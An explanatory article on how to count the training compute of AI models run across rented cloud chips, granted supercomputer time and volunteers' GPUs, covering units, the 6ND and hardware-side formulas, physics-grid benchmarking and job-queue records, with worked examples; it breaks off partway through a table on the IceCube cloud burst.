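# Accounting for AI training compute spread across cloud, grant-funded and volunteer hardware

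## What has to be counted, and who holds the records

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. Nearly all of this arithmetic happens on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips. The total helps people estimate what the model cost, how much energy it took and, roughly, how capable it is likely to be. When one company trains a model on its own machines, its logs record the total. Some runs use machines that belong to several owners, so no single log covers everything.

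Suppose a university group trains a language model on three sets of hardware. It rents 32 Nvidia H100 chips from a cloud company for ten days. A research grant gives it 20,000 hours on a supercomputing centre's older A100 chips. And 200 volunteers run the group's program on gaming graphics cards at home, processing 40 million training examples in total. The cloud company can see only the 7,680 hours of H100 time. The centre can see 20,000 hours of A100 time, some of which the group may have used for a different model. The group's server has a count of the examples the volunteers processed, but no reliable record of their hours. Only the group can collect all three figures, and it cannot add them directly because they are in different units.

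The example is fictional, but two real projects come close to it. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes how 40 volunteers with 91 devices trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, alongside 16 rented cloud chips. That run had no grant. *The PATh to NAIRR* (Ross, 2026) reports an experiment with grants but no home volunteers. It trained more than 30 versions of a protein model, deliberately moving the work to new sites along the way. It ran on Amazon's cloud, four US supercomputers, and GPUs that institutions lend to researchers through a shared pool called OSPool. Ross reports a total of 19,695 GPU-hours on nine types of GPU, but that total does not establish the number of operations.

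### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second, and manufacturers publish a peak value for each chip. A GPU-hour is one GPU (or similar chip) occupied for one hour, whatever its model or speed.

No chip reaches its peak for long in real training, because it spends time waiting for data, for memory or for other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the training workload really uses. The four quantities fit together simply:

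training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s running at 40% utilisation performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At 20% it performs half that, but both appear in the records as one GPU-hour. The calculation needs a separate line for each type of chip.

### Compute performed and compute used

A compute total can include all the operations that machines carried out for the run (compute performed) or only those whose results entered the final model (compute used). The gap between the two tends to be wider on borrowed hardware. When an owner takes a machine back, the run loses any work done since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state). A volunteer's result may arrive too late to use, or a project may give two volunteers the same piece of work to compare their answers.

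A recent run shows how the gap arises. In May and June 2026, Pluralis Research trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters on its own machines and 330 outside ones, most of them with consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the "compute performed" at 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP. An outside machine usually joined with an outdated copy of its part of the model. For 400 training steps it only received updates. For the next 100 steps it processed training data to warm up its optimiser, the component that decides how far to move each parameter, but the average that the machines shared still excluded its parameters.

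On a strict reading, those 100 steps count as compute performed but not as compute used. The amount is probably small. After the run opened to the public, there were 669 joins, about 60 outside machines at any one time and roughly 55,000 steps, so warm-up comes to about 2% of the outsiders' work if every join went through all of it. The boundary is also unclear, because a machine in warm-up passes its intermediate results to machines whose work does count as used, and it keeps the warmed-up optimiser afterwards. Anyone who reports compute used has to decide how to treat such cases, which is a good reason to report compute performed as well.

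### Three kinds of hardware and their records

A cloud provider's bill normally lists the type of machine, the hours and the price. The provider holds the original and the customer has a copy. The price alone is a poor guide to compute. Erben, Mayer and Jacobsen (2024), in *How Can We Train Deep Learning Models Across Clouds and Continents?*, list hourly prices for Nvidia's T4 chip in the western US in April 2023. Microsoft charged $0.134 for a machine it could take back at any moment, and Amazon charged $0.802 for one without that condition. A thousand dollars therefore bought between about 1,250 and 7,500 hours on the same chip. Even a bill that lists the hours does not show utilisation, and it may not identify the model the customer was training.

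CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the large cloud providers all give customers tools for tracking usage, but that there is no common standard for recording it. A developer that uses three compute providers therefore has to make its own rules for combining their records. CSET contrasts this with financial accounting, where shared rules let a company with accounts at several banks produce one set of books.

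The body that runs granted hardware records how much each research group uses. One example is the National Research Platform, a US network of more than 1,400 GPUs that universities and other institutions contribute. Weitzel, Graves and colleagues (2025) report in *The National Research Platform* that 412 research groups used 6,605,042 GPU-hours over twelve months. That count is exact, but it gives equal weight to an hour on every GPU, from gaming cards several generations old to Nvidia's H200. Average GPU utilisation across the platform was 21% before the operators introduced a reservation system for one popular chip, and 31% after it. The paper does not define utilisation, and monitoring tools often report the share of time a chip is busy rather than the share of its peak speed it reaches. Under either definition, converting 6.6 million GPU-hours to a number of operations would require much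 more information.

Volunteers' machines leave the weakest record, since the project's server records mainly what the machines send it. The sahajBERT organisers ran a dashboard showing how many examples each participant had processed and how much time each had contributed. Pluralis collected far more, including GPU utilisation and processed batches, but the contributors' own machines reported those figures, and Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator had no privileged channel for confirming that a machine was doing its work. The machines found one another through a shared directory whose entries expired soon after a machine left, so Pluralis had to run a separate program that copied the directory at intervals to keep any history of who took part.

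| Hardware | Usual record | Who holds it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud chips | Bill: machine type, hours, price | Provider, with a copy for the customer | Utilisation; often the model trained; use of other providers |
| Granted research time | Allocation ledger: GPU-hours per group | The grant body or computing centre | Utilisation; often the chip type; which of the group's models the hours served |
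| Volunteers' machines | Server log: examples or batches processed, time connected | The project | Independent evidence of the hardware and of the work done |

The rows in the table can overlap. Some sahajBERT volunteers had no suitable hardware and could use free cloud notebooks, so a cloud company held the usage record and the project received no bill. The Amazon time in Ross's experiment came through a research allocation, so the same hours could appear in both Amazon's records and the grant body's, and adding the two would count them twice. Some contributors are volunteers only in a loose sense. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train over the internet, but each participant brought eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips and the system offered rewards for the work.

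### Distributed and decentralised training

How many records exist, and whether anyone can collect them, depends on who runs the job. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, criticise policy discussions for conflating distributed and decentralised training. They define distributed training as training that a central entity coordinates across physically distant pools of compute. They define decentralised training as training that uses compute provided by a community and has no central coordinating entity.

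They also sort training runs by the number of parties that contribute compute and the number of locations. A run with one party in one location, such as xAI's Grok 3, is ordinary centralised training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has one party and many locations, which makes it distributed. They class INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained over the internet, as decentralised because it has many parties and many locations. They give no example of many parties in one location and mark that category with a question mark.

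The grid does not quite match the definitions, because the definitions depend on coordination, which neither axis measures. Pluralis's run belongs beside INTELLECT-1 on the grid, yet Avraham and colleagues write that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". The company decided who could join, and it kept the first and last parts of the model on its own machines. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training system had become fully decentralised when they wrote. The existing runs better fit a looser sense of "decentralised", in which many parties contribute the hardware and none has full control.

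Whether someone coordinates a training run matters more for counting its compute than where the hardware is. GPT-4.5 may have been trained in several data centres, but one company could add up the hours. The university group in the opening example uses hardware from hundreds of owners, but all the volunteers' work passes through its server. If a run ever has no coordinator, there may be no central log, and somebody would have to reconstruct the total from whatever records the participants kept.

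### Who wants the total, and how good it has to be

The developer wants to know whether the run will finish on time and within budget. Errors of a few per cent can matter, and the developer should count all compute performed, including failed work, because failed work on a rented chip costs as much as successful work. Proof that the work was done is hardly an issue for machines the developer controls and becomes one only for the volunteers' share.

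FLOP is less useful to a funder, which has good reason to count hours because a chip that sits reserved and idle is unavailable to everyone else. The funder can usually read those hours from its own ledger, but the ledger cannot show what they were used for. Weitzel and colleagues describe intruders who mined cryptocurrency on the National Research Platform through services that users had left unsecured. Such hours can look like ordinary research use in an account that records only the group and the time, so the operators had to install software that monitors which programs are running.

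Researchers who compare models can use much rougher numbers, because the models often differ by factors of ten or more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers, requires only one significant figure, so a stated total of 3 × 10^22 FLOP could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5 × 10^22. Researchers do need to know the method, so that they can tell whether two totals cover the same stages of training, but they seldom get this information. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied the index's criteria to 41 openly available models or groups of models and found that only two met the criterion for the compute of the final training run. Some of the others had published GPU-hours or compute budgets, but without enough detail about the method or the stage. OLMo 2 was one of the two that passed, but its successor, OLMo 3, did not.

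The accuracy a regulator needs depends on how close the total is to a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which some laws attach duties to a model. An error of a factor of two doesn't matter if a run used a tenth of that amount, but at 95% of the threshold an error of 6% can change whether the duties apply. The regulator also needs the strongest proof of the four, since the figure comes from the developer, who may prefer it to be low. It can't just ask a cloud company for the total, because a developer might divide the run among several providers (compute structuring), each of which sees only its own part.

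### Two separate problems

One difficulty is combining records, even honest ones. If everyone in the opening example were scrupulous, the group would still have a mix of H100 hours, A100 hours and training examples, with missing utilisation figures and perhaps some hours recorded twice. Solving this requires conversion rules, common formats and better logs.

Someone may also have a reason to falsify the records. Volunteers gain by overstating their work if the project pays them or ranks them, as Pluralis did with a public contribution score, while a developer close to a threshold gains by understating the total. These errors won't necessarily cancel out.

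Standardizing compute records does little to prevent false entries, and vice versa. The kind of standard format that CSET wants can hold a false entry as easily as a true one. Cryptographic signatures are an obvious defence against forgery, but they don't make the units consistent. Pluralis's monitoring program accepted progress reports only if an authorized machine had signed them, which identified the sender but didn't guarantee that the reported numbers were correct.

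## Converting hours on different chips into one total

An Nvidia H100 has about six times the peak speed of an RTX 4090, a gaming card that a volunteer might have at home. Combining hours on both into one total requires a weight for each type of chip. The weight could be the chip's number of cores, its peak speed, or its measured speed on a test program. Another method ignores the hardware and calculates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data.

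### How much GPU-hours differ

Some of the best evidence comes from simulations for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, a particle detector in the ice at the South Pole. These simulate how light travels through the ice, and they split into thousands of independent jobs that can run on almost any GPU. *The anachronism of whole-GPU accounting* (Sfiligoi, Schultz and colleagues, 2022) timed a precise version and a fast version of the simulation on 14 GPU models, some in a research cluster and others in Google's cloud.

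In the precise version, an old Quadro M8000 finished two jobs a day and an A100 finished up to 23. The spread was also about tenfold in the fast version. Counting compute in GPU-hours would give the owners of both chips the same credit per hour.

Sfiligoi and colleagues proposed counting GPU core hours instead. A core is one of the many small arithmetic units on a GPU. The M8000 has 1,664 and the A100 has 6,912. Software can read this number automatically. Dividing each chip's output by its core count reduced the spread to about threefold, which they considered typical of the differences between CPU cores.

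Their measurements also show how sharing a GPU distorts the count. A CPU has to prepare the work for each IceCube job, and a fast GPU is often idle while it waits, so it makes sense to run several jobs on one GPU at once. In the fast version, an A100 in Google's cloud took about 14 minutes per job when running one at a time. With seven jobs sharing the chip, each took 22 minutes, but the chip finished 19 jobs an hour instead of four. If the log records a whole GPU for every job, it will show seven GPU-hours for each hour the chip runs. Each job will also appear to use about 60% more GPU time than it did alone, although its real share of the chip's time has fallen to about three minutes.

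Core hours solve part of this problem. Operators can split an A100 into as many as seven hardware partitions, and software inside a partition can read how many cores it has. When jobs take turns on the whole chip instead, the software needs another way to find each job's share, and in 2022 Sfiligoi and colleagues knew of no standard one.

For AI training, core hours can be badly misleading. NVIDIA lists 16,384 cores for the RTX 4090, so an hour on that card would count as 2.4 A100 hours. But most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which runs on separate circuits called tensor cores, where the RTX 4090's peak speed is only about half the A100's. The threefold spread that Sfiligoi and colleagues found applies only to their simulation and the chips they tested.

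### Newer units

No single unit has replaced the GPU-hour since then. *Defining a canonical unit for accounting purposes* (Andrijauskas, Sfiligoi and Würthwein, 2023) proposed a unit that combines GPUs, CPUs, memory and temporary storage. This makes billing fairer, because a job that takes most of a machine's memory may leave its GPU useless to anyone else. But the paper lets each provider choose its own definition of the unit, so two providers' totals still need converting.

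Other schemes use peak speed as the weight. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025) describes the charging system of ACCESS, a US programme that allocates time on research supercomputers, as similar to multiplying time by the machine's peak performance, and compares it with charging by time, energy or carbon. Financial and commercial units work in much the same way. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a unit for compute futures that CME Group, a US exchange operator, and the data company Silicon Data announced in May 2026. One unit equals an hour of 16-bit arithmetic on one H100, and preset coefficients convert hours on other chips. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills in units of 312 trillion FLOP/s for one hour, which matches the peak speed of an A100. Li and colleagues found at least five different uses of the name "standard compute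 unit" or "standardized compute unit", so a total in such units means little without the definition.

Writers on AI often use H100-equivalents, which express computing capacity as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. An A100 is about 0.32 of an H100-equivalent and an RTX 4090 is about 0.17. These figures are easy to calculate, but they leave out utilisation. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of an Nvidia system that divides the work of running trained models between two groups of specialised chips. This raises utilisation but not peak speed, so the number of H100-equivalents stays the same.

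The gap between peak-based weights and real performance is uncertain. Li and colleagues work for a company that is developing its own unit, which accounts for five hardware properties. They compared weights calculated from datasheets with weights the company had calibrated empirically. The two differed by 10.5% for Nvidia's H200, 74.2% for AMD's MI300X and about 31% for two Chinese chips, and not all in the same direction. They conclude that datasheets are not a sufficient basis for measurement. They checked several of the datasheet figures, but the calibrated weights are the company's own, so calibration errors could explain part of the gap.

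### Two routes to a number of operations

None of these units is a number of operations, which is what training compute means. There are two ways to get one. The model-side count for a language model is:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. Tokens in text that the program goes through twice count twice. For each token, the program multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

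The hardware-side count applies the formula from the previous section to each type of chip and adds the results:

C = sum over chip types of (hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Experts disagree about whether to prefer the model-side or the hardware-side count. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large database of AI models, uses the model-side count when it has enough information, because the hardware-side count usually requires guessing utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page illustrates this with iGPT-L, a version of the image model ImageGPT. The developer reported roughly 2,500 days of V100 time, and Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend the hardware-side count for regulators. Their report for the European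 Commission's Joint Research Centre argues that it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to disclose the model's design or the size of its dataset.

The two routes also leave out different things.

A training program normally stores intermediate results from the forward pass through the model and uses them in the backward pass. If memory is short, it can discard them and calculate them again, which is called recomputation. Recalculating everything adds two operations per parameter per token, so the chips perform about 8ND operations, a third more than the formula's 6ND. This matters for volunteers' hardware because gaming cards have much less memory than data-centre chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* leaving recomputation out because it saves memory without making the model more capable. Casper, Bailey and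 Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count it because they think such exclusions let developers game the total. For a record of compute performed, Casper and colleagues are right, because the chips carried out the extra operations.

D is usually the number of tokens that went into the final model, so it leaves out lost work, duplicate work and experimental versions that the developer abandoned. The hours on a bill normally include all of these, and may include work for other models. For this reason, the Joint Research Centre report treats the hardware-side count as a natural ceiling on the total.

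**Number format.** Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak speed. The format doesn't affect the model-side count, but the hardware-side count has to use the peak speed for the format the run used. Someone who assumes 16-bit for an 8-bit run will be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Joint Research Centre report oddly suggests replacing 6ND with as little as 0.16ND for models with 1-bit parameters. It gets this figure by dividing 6 by the energy saving, which is about 38-fold, but the number of operations doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to energy use.

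**Sparse models.** Some models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each token to a few subnetworks. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, because using the full number would often inflate the total several times over. The hardware-side count needs no adjustment.

The 6ND formula omits the compute that language models use to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The error is small for most current models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on passages of 131,000. The Joint Research Centre report compares the two methods for this model. 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25.

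With so many omissions, checking each count against the other would be useful. The Joint Research Centre report did this for 23 models in Epoch's database and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. It suggests that developers report both estimates and take their geometric mean, which would typically be within about 18% of either one. The mean is a reasonable compromise, but it can't correct a mistake that affects both estimates.

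The two estimates may also be less independent than they look. Developers often report model FLOP utilisation, which compares the tokens processed per second with the maximum the hardware could process. For a language model, they multiply tokens per second by 6N and divide by the peak speed. Putting that figure into the hardware-side formula cancels out the peak speed and gives 6ND again, so the two totals will agree even if the program recomputed a lot. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as on-chip counters that record the number of operations performed. Published utilisation figures of any kind are scarce. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute.

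### One run counted both ways

Suppose a group trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The model-side count is 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The group used 20,000 hours on rented H100s, 25,000 hours of granted A100 time and 15,000 hours on volunteers' RTX 4090s. The next step is to find each chip's peak speed. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in the common 16-bit format BF16, with an asterisk. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, the asterisk means "with sparsity", and the normal figure is half as large. The chip can reach the higher speed only when half the parameters in each small block are zero, so that it can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition, so the right number is about 989 trillion.

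For the A100, NVIDIA lists 16-bit peaks of 312 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity and 624 trillion with it, and the first is the one to use. The RTX 4090 is harder because NVIDIA lists 16-bit tensor-core peaks of 165.2, 330.3, 330.4 and 660.6 trillion FLOP/s, depending on sparsity and the precision used to add up the results. The lowest, 165.2 trillion, applies to BF16 training without sparsity.

Assume that utilisation was 40% on the data-centre chips and 25% on the volunteers' cards.

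| Chip | Hours | Share of hours | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilisation | FLOP | Share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 20,000 | 33% | 989 | 40% | 2.85 × 10^22 | 68% |
| A100 | 25,000 | 42% | 312 | 40% | 1.12 × 10^22 | 27% |
| RTX 4090 | 15,000 | 25% | 165.2 | 25% | 0.22 × 10^22 | 5% |
| Total | 60,000 | 100% | | | 4.19 × 10^22 | 100% |

The hours in this example were chosen so that the two totals match, which would seldom happen in a real run. The important difference is between the two share columns. The volunteers supplied a quarter of the hours but about a twentieth of the operations, because one H100-hour was equivalent to almost ten of theirs. Measured in GPU core hours, their contribution would have been larger than that of the A100s, even though the A100s did five times as much arithmetic.

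Converting the hours to H100-equivalents gives a more accurate total. The 60,000 hours become about 30,400 H100-equivalent hours, which at 40% utilisation is 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This is 3% too high because it assumes that the volunteers' cards also reached 40% utilisation.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the table. Epoch gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs, and the Joint Research Centre report gives 20–60% for language models. Changing one assumption at a time shows where an error would hurt:

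| Change | Total FLOP | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 utilisation 10% | 4.06 × 10^22 | −3% |
| RTX 4090 utilisation 50% | 4.42 × 10^22 | +5% |
| H100 utilisation 30% | 3.48 × 10^22 | −17% |
| H100 and A100 utilisation 30% | 3.20 × 10^22 | −24% |
| H100 and A100 utilisation 50% | 5.19 × 10^22 | +24% |
| H100 peak with sparsity | 7.05 × 10^22 | +68% |

Even if the volunteers had invented all their hours, the total would be only about 5% too high. Misreading one asterisk on the H100 page causes a far larger error, and so does ordinary uncertainty about the rented chips. A group in this position should therefore start by getting a measured utilisation figure for the H100s. The priorities would be different if volunteers supplied most of the hardware.

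The group can also use a different method for each source. Its server counts the training examples that volunteers process, and this count is better suited to the model-side calculation than to estimating hours. In the table, the volunteers' share is equivalent to passing 53 billion tokens through the whole model. If the server had counted only 30 billion, the volunteers' utilisation would have been about 14%, or they would have worked fewer hours than they reported. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, too little for ordinary training of a 7-billion-parameter model, so each volunteer would probably hold only part of the model, and N for that volunteer must be the number of parameters in that part.

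The group has to avoid using both routes for the same work. If D already includes the volunteers' tokens, adding their hours would count their work twice.

### Measuring speed with a benchmark

Particle physicists have a longer history of combining hours from many owners' machines. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which processes data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, has around 1.3 million CPU cores in 164 data centres. Each site runs a benchmark, a standard test program, and reports a score per core. The grid multiplies core-hours by that score rather than relying on peak speeds.

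The current benchmark, HEPScore23, consists of seven real workloads from five physics experiments. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) describes the score as a single number that correlates closely with the amount of LHC scientific work a machine can do in a given time. The score needs no separate utilisation figure, because waiting for data or memory already lowers it. But it is only valid for programs similar to those workloads, and converting it into FLOP requires further measurements.

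A score is also only useful if it is correct. Sites report theirs once a year as an average over their different CPU models. *Continuous calibration and monitoring of WLCG site corepower with HEPScore23* (Szczepanek and Giordano, 2025) points out that until recently there was no direct way to validate these figures. In *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite*, Szczepanek, Giordano and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to do this for ATLAS, one of the collider's experiments. Every four hours, the system sent the benchmark to each site's job queues as if it were an ordinary job. The benchmark ran 187,045 times at 139 sites and took up 0.06% of the computing time.

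There was enough data to compare published and measured speeds at 72 sites. Because the measurements were uncertain, only differences of more than 25% counted as significant, and 32% of the sites had at least one that large. One group of machines with processors from 2012 was slower than its published score, while a group with newer Arm processors was almost twice as fast as its published score.

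The main cause seems to have been neglect. Administrators had set up 80% of the queues by copying existing ones, and Szczepanek and colleagues found that 50% had inherited the old speed along with the other settings. How busy the machines were also affected the results, but the discrepancies remained even among fully loaded machines.

When averaged across all the sites and weighted by the work each did, measured speed was 6% higher than published speed. The grid's total was therefore fairly accurate even though many of the entries were not. That is reassuring for a planner who needs the total, but less so for a site that wants proper credit or for anyone whose run uses only a few sites.

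The *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023) warns that a cloud provider may offer several CPU models under one machine type and hide which one the customer gets, so the customer can't be sure which benchmark score applies. Frequent automatic testing helps with this problem and with new hardware, which quickly makes manual benchmarks obsolete. *GlideinBenchmark* (2025) describes a tool that collects benchmark results through the same system that physicists use to reserve machines at remote sites.

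HEPScore still has no finished GPU version. In May 2026, *HEP Benchmarking* (Hofsaess, 2026) reported that a working group was "intensifying the development" of one. It listed the difficulties as the variety of chip designs, software heavily tuned for particular workloads, and the speed at which hardware and software change. For now, a group training a model can use the simpler method of running its own training program on each type of chip for a few minutes and recording the tokens per second. That gives accurate weights for that model, though the group would need to repeat the test for the next one.

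### When the chip model is missing

All the hardware-side methods require the chip model, which some logs don't record. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page estimates the cost of renting the computing time that one of the university's clusters provided. The cluster delivered 810,100 GPU-hours in the year to date. Its accounting software records that a job used a GPU but not which model, so the operators can't multiply each model's hours by its price.

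The operators price every hour at the average rate for the GPUs installed at the time. This assumes that people used each GPU model in proportion to how many were installed, which the operators say is "certainly not exactly true". Researchers compete hardest for the newest cards, so the estimate of $2.7 million is probably too low.

The same gap would be worse in a FLOP calculation. In 2023 most of the cluster's GPUs were A40s, which have a 16-bit peak of about 150 trillion FLOP/s. By 2026 the H200, which has the same peak as the H100, dominated. At 40% utilisation, 810,100 hours would be about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP if every job had run on A40s and 1.2 × 10^24 if every job had run on H200s. The true figure is somewhere in between, and a list of installed hardware would narrow the range. But the list wouldn't show which chips a particular group used, so the FLOP per hour for a single training run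 could still fall anywhere in that nearly sevenfold range. The easiest remedy is to record the chip model with each job while it runs.

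## Using a central job queue as the record of compute

Recording the chip model with each job is easier when all jobs pass through the same software. A central job queue holds the list of work units, sends them to machines and records what they return. Scientists use such queues to run programs on machines that belong to many institutions, so one log can cover several kinds of hardware. *Machine Learning-Driven Predictive Resource Management in Complex Science Workflows* (2025) describes PanDA, which distributes work for the ATLAS experiment and can send jobs to the LHC grid, supercomputers, commercial clouds and volunteers' computers.

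### One job from submission to usage record

Ross ran the protein-model experiment from the first section on HTCondor, an open-source queueing system. A typical job trained a model for one epoch, or one pass through the training data, which took about 20 hours on an A100 (Ross, 2025, *Throughput Machine Learning*).

The researcher writes a short file that names the program and lists what it needs, such as one GPU, a minimum amount of GPU memory and some disk space. A server called the access point stores the request in its queue under a unique identifier.

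The access point usually can't start a program on a distant supercomputer, which has its own queue and rules. The solution is a pilot job, a placeholder that reserves a machine at the remote site and then fetches real work from the central queue. Mazzucato, Mambelli and Coimbra (2023), in *DGaaS*, describe pilots that test and prepare the machine, run one or more users' jobs, and then clean up. Researchers can also use their own allocation at a supercomputing centre to add machines temporarily to their HTCondor queue, which is called an annex in HTCondor.

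Once the pilot is running, it reports the machine's processors, memory and GPUs to HTCondor's central manager, which matches the machine with a waiting job. Similarly, *High-Throughput Computing on High-Performance Platforms* (2017) explains that PanDA requests a job from the central server when the pilot becomes available. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Pilot-Job Systems* (2015) calls this late binding. The researcher's original request is therefore a poor source for the chip model, because it contains only minimum requirements, which several types of chip may meet.

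Each job downloads the data and the latest checkpoint, trains for one epoch and sends back a new checkpoint. If the owner takes the machine back before the job finishes, the job returns to the queue and starts again from the last checkpoint, perhaps on a different type of chip. When the job finishes, HTCondor adds it to a history of completed jobs, and an accounting program can turn that entry into a usage record showing who ran what, on which hardware, and when it started and ended.

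### The fields a compute total needs

To calculate training compute, and to check it later, a group needs a longer record than a cloud bill:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Job identifier and attempt number | Separates a retry from new work |
| Training run and stage | Assigns the job to the right model |
| Site and owner of the machine | Allows comparison with the owner's own records |
| Chip model, number of chips, share of each chip | Gives the peak speed |
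| Start and stop time of every attempt | Gives the GPU-hours |
| Number format and measured utilisation | Converts GPU-hours to operations |
| Tokens or examples processed | Allows a model-side count |
| Outcome, and the checkpoint returned | Separates compute used from compute performed |

Few job queues record everything needed to account for compute by default. *Towards an Introspective Dynamic Model of Globally Distributed Computing Infrastructures* (2025) analysed five months of records from the PanDA workload management system, which included waiting times, execution times, errors, CPU counts and data traffic. The researchers had to estimate the total computation in each job from the capabilities of the site that ran it.

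Some of the missing fields are easy to add. Ross wrote a program that generated the chain of jobs for each training run and labelled each job with the run's unique code and the epoch number. Without a code like that, the university group in the opening example would struggle to divide its 20,000 A100-hours between two models. Utilisation and token counts are harder to add, because the training program has to measure them and attach them to the job's record.

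### The METL experiment

Ross's experiment is a good test of how much a queue's totals can show. The model was METL, a protein language model from the Gitter Lab that researchers can use to predict the effects of changing a protein. It learns first from about 10 million simulations of how proteins behave and then from about 100 laboratory measurements.

Ross wanted to know whether repeatedly moving training between sites and types of chip would make a model worse. All the jobs went through one access point. Those outside OSPool ran in annexes on four supercomputers (Anvil, Bridges-2, Delta and Expanse), using grants from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to computing. The project had also received time on Jetstream2, but Ross did not later list it among the resources used, so a list of grants is not a reliable list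 of the hardware behind a model.

After each epoch, the next job started at a different site, using the previous job's checkpoint. The heterogeneous runs used 19,695 GPU-hours, completed 1,261 epochs and moved about 43.4 terabytes of data. Ross counts six resources if OSPool is treated as one, or 13 sites if each contributing OSPool site is counted separately.

For comparison, Ross trained other copies at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC), keeping each to a single machine or a single type of GPU. The comparison covered how quickly the error fell during training and how well the predictions correlated with the results of Rosetta, a program that simulates proteins. Models converged similarly in both settings, but the results of the mixed runs varied more. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) says the team trained the models "without any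 degradation in quality", which is a little too strong given the higher variance. The similar convergence suggests that an epoch spread across sites provides about as much training as an epoch at one site, so epochs from both kinds of run can be counted together.

Getting the jobs to run was harder. By the end of April 2025, the first heterogeneous run had completed only 8 of its roughly 30 epochs. The access point labelled every job "medium" length by default, which caused trouble because epochs took 18 to 25 hours. Some jobs failed to match any machine when the request specified a minimum GPU memory. HTCondor put others on hold for using more resources than they had requested, even when they were alone on the machine. An annex could not be created until a job that needed it was in the queue, and many of the supercomputing centres required two-factor login, so a script couldn't open annexes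 overnight. More than a year later, Ross still said the annex software was built on assumptions that made automation difficult.

These failures can also distort the accounts. A centre normally charges for the time a machine is reserved, so if a pilot has started but its job is on hold, the grant pays for hours in which no training happens. The queue's record of completed jobs will not include those hours.

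### Why the METL totals give no FLOP figure

The hardware-side formula requires hours for each type of chip, but the 19,695 hours are a total across nine types. If all nine had peak speeds between the A100's and the H100's, the compute could range from 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP (every hour on an A100 at 20% utilisation) to 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP (every hour on an H100 at 60%), almost ten times as much. Slower chips would widen the range further.

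The question can't be resolved from the epoch times either. Each epoch averaged 15.6 GPU-hours, less than the 18 to 25 hours Ross reported in 2025. The difference could come from faster chips, changes to the program or totals that combine two variants of the model. Calculating compute from the model would require each variant's parameter count and number of epochs, and the length of the protein sequences.

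With those figures, epochs would be a better starting point than hours, because every epoch of one variant processes the same data and so takes about the same number of operations on any chip. However, a count of completed epochs omits the compute used in interrupted ones. A total for the whole experiment would also cover more than 30 models, while a compute threshold would normally apply to one.

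### The IceCube burst

METL's jobs were long and few. The best example for judging whether a queue can keep track of a very large pool is an experiment on 16 November 2019 (Zverina, 2019, *SDSC and IceCube Center Conduct GPU Cloudburst Experiment*). A team tried to rent, for a couple of hours, every GPU that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had available, and ran IceCube's simulations of light on the GPUs it got.

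Sfiligoi, Wuerthwein and colleagues (2020), in *Running a Pre-Exascale, Geographically Distributed, Multi-Cloud Scientific Simulation*, report a peak of about 51,500 GPUs, spread over 28 cloud regions and eight generations of Nvidia hardware. HTCondor managed them as one pool but with several queues, because a single queue process could manage only about 12,000 running jobs. The team used ten queues for GPU jobs and another 20 for jobs on the machines' CPUs. The scheduler kept roughly the same number of jobs running from each GPU queue, so omitting one of those queues from the accounts would have missed about a tenth of the GPU jobs.

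Unlike the METL totals, the published IceCube figures include hours for each type of chip:

| GPU | Hours | Share of hours | Share of peak compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 18,200 | 19% | 35% |
| P100 | 16,000 | 17% | 21% |
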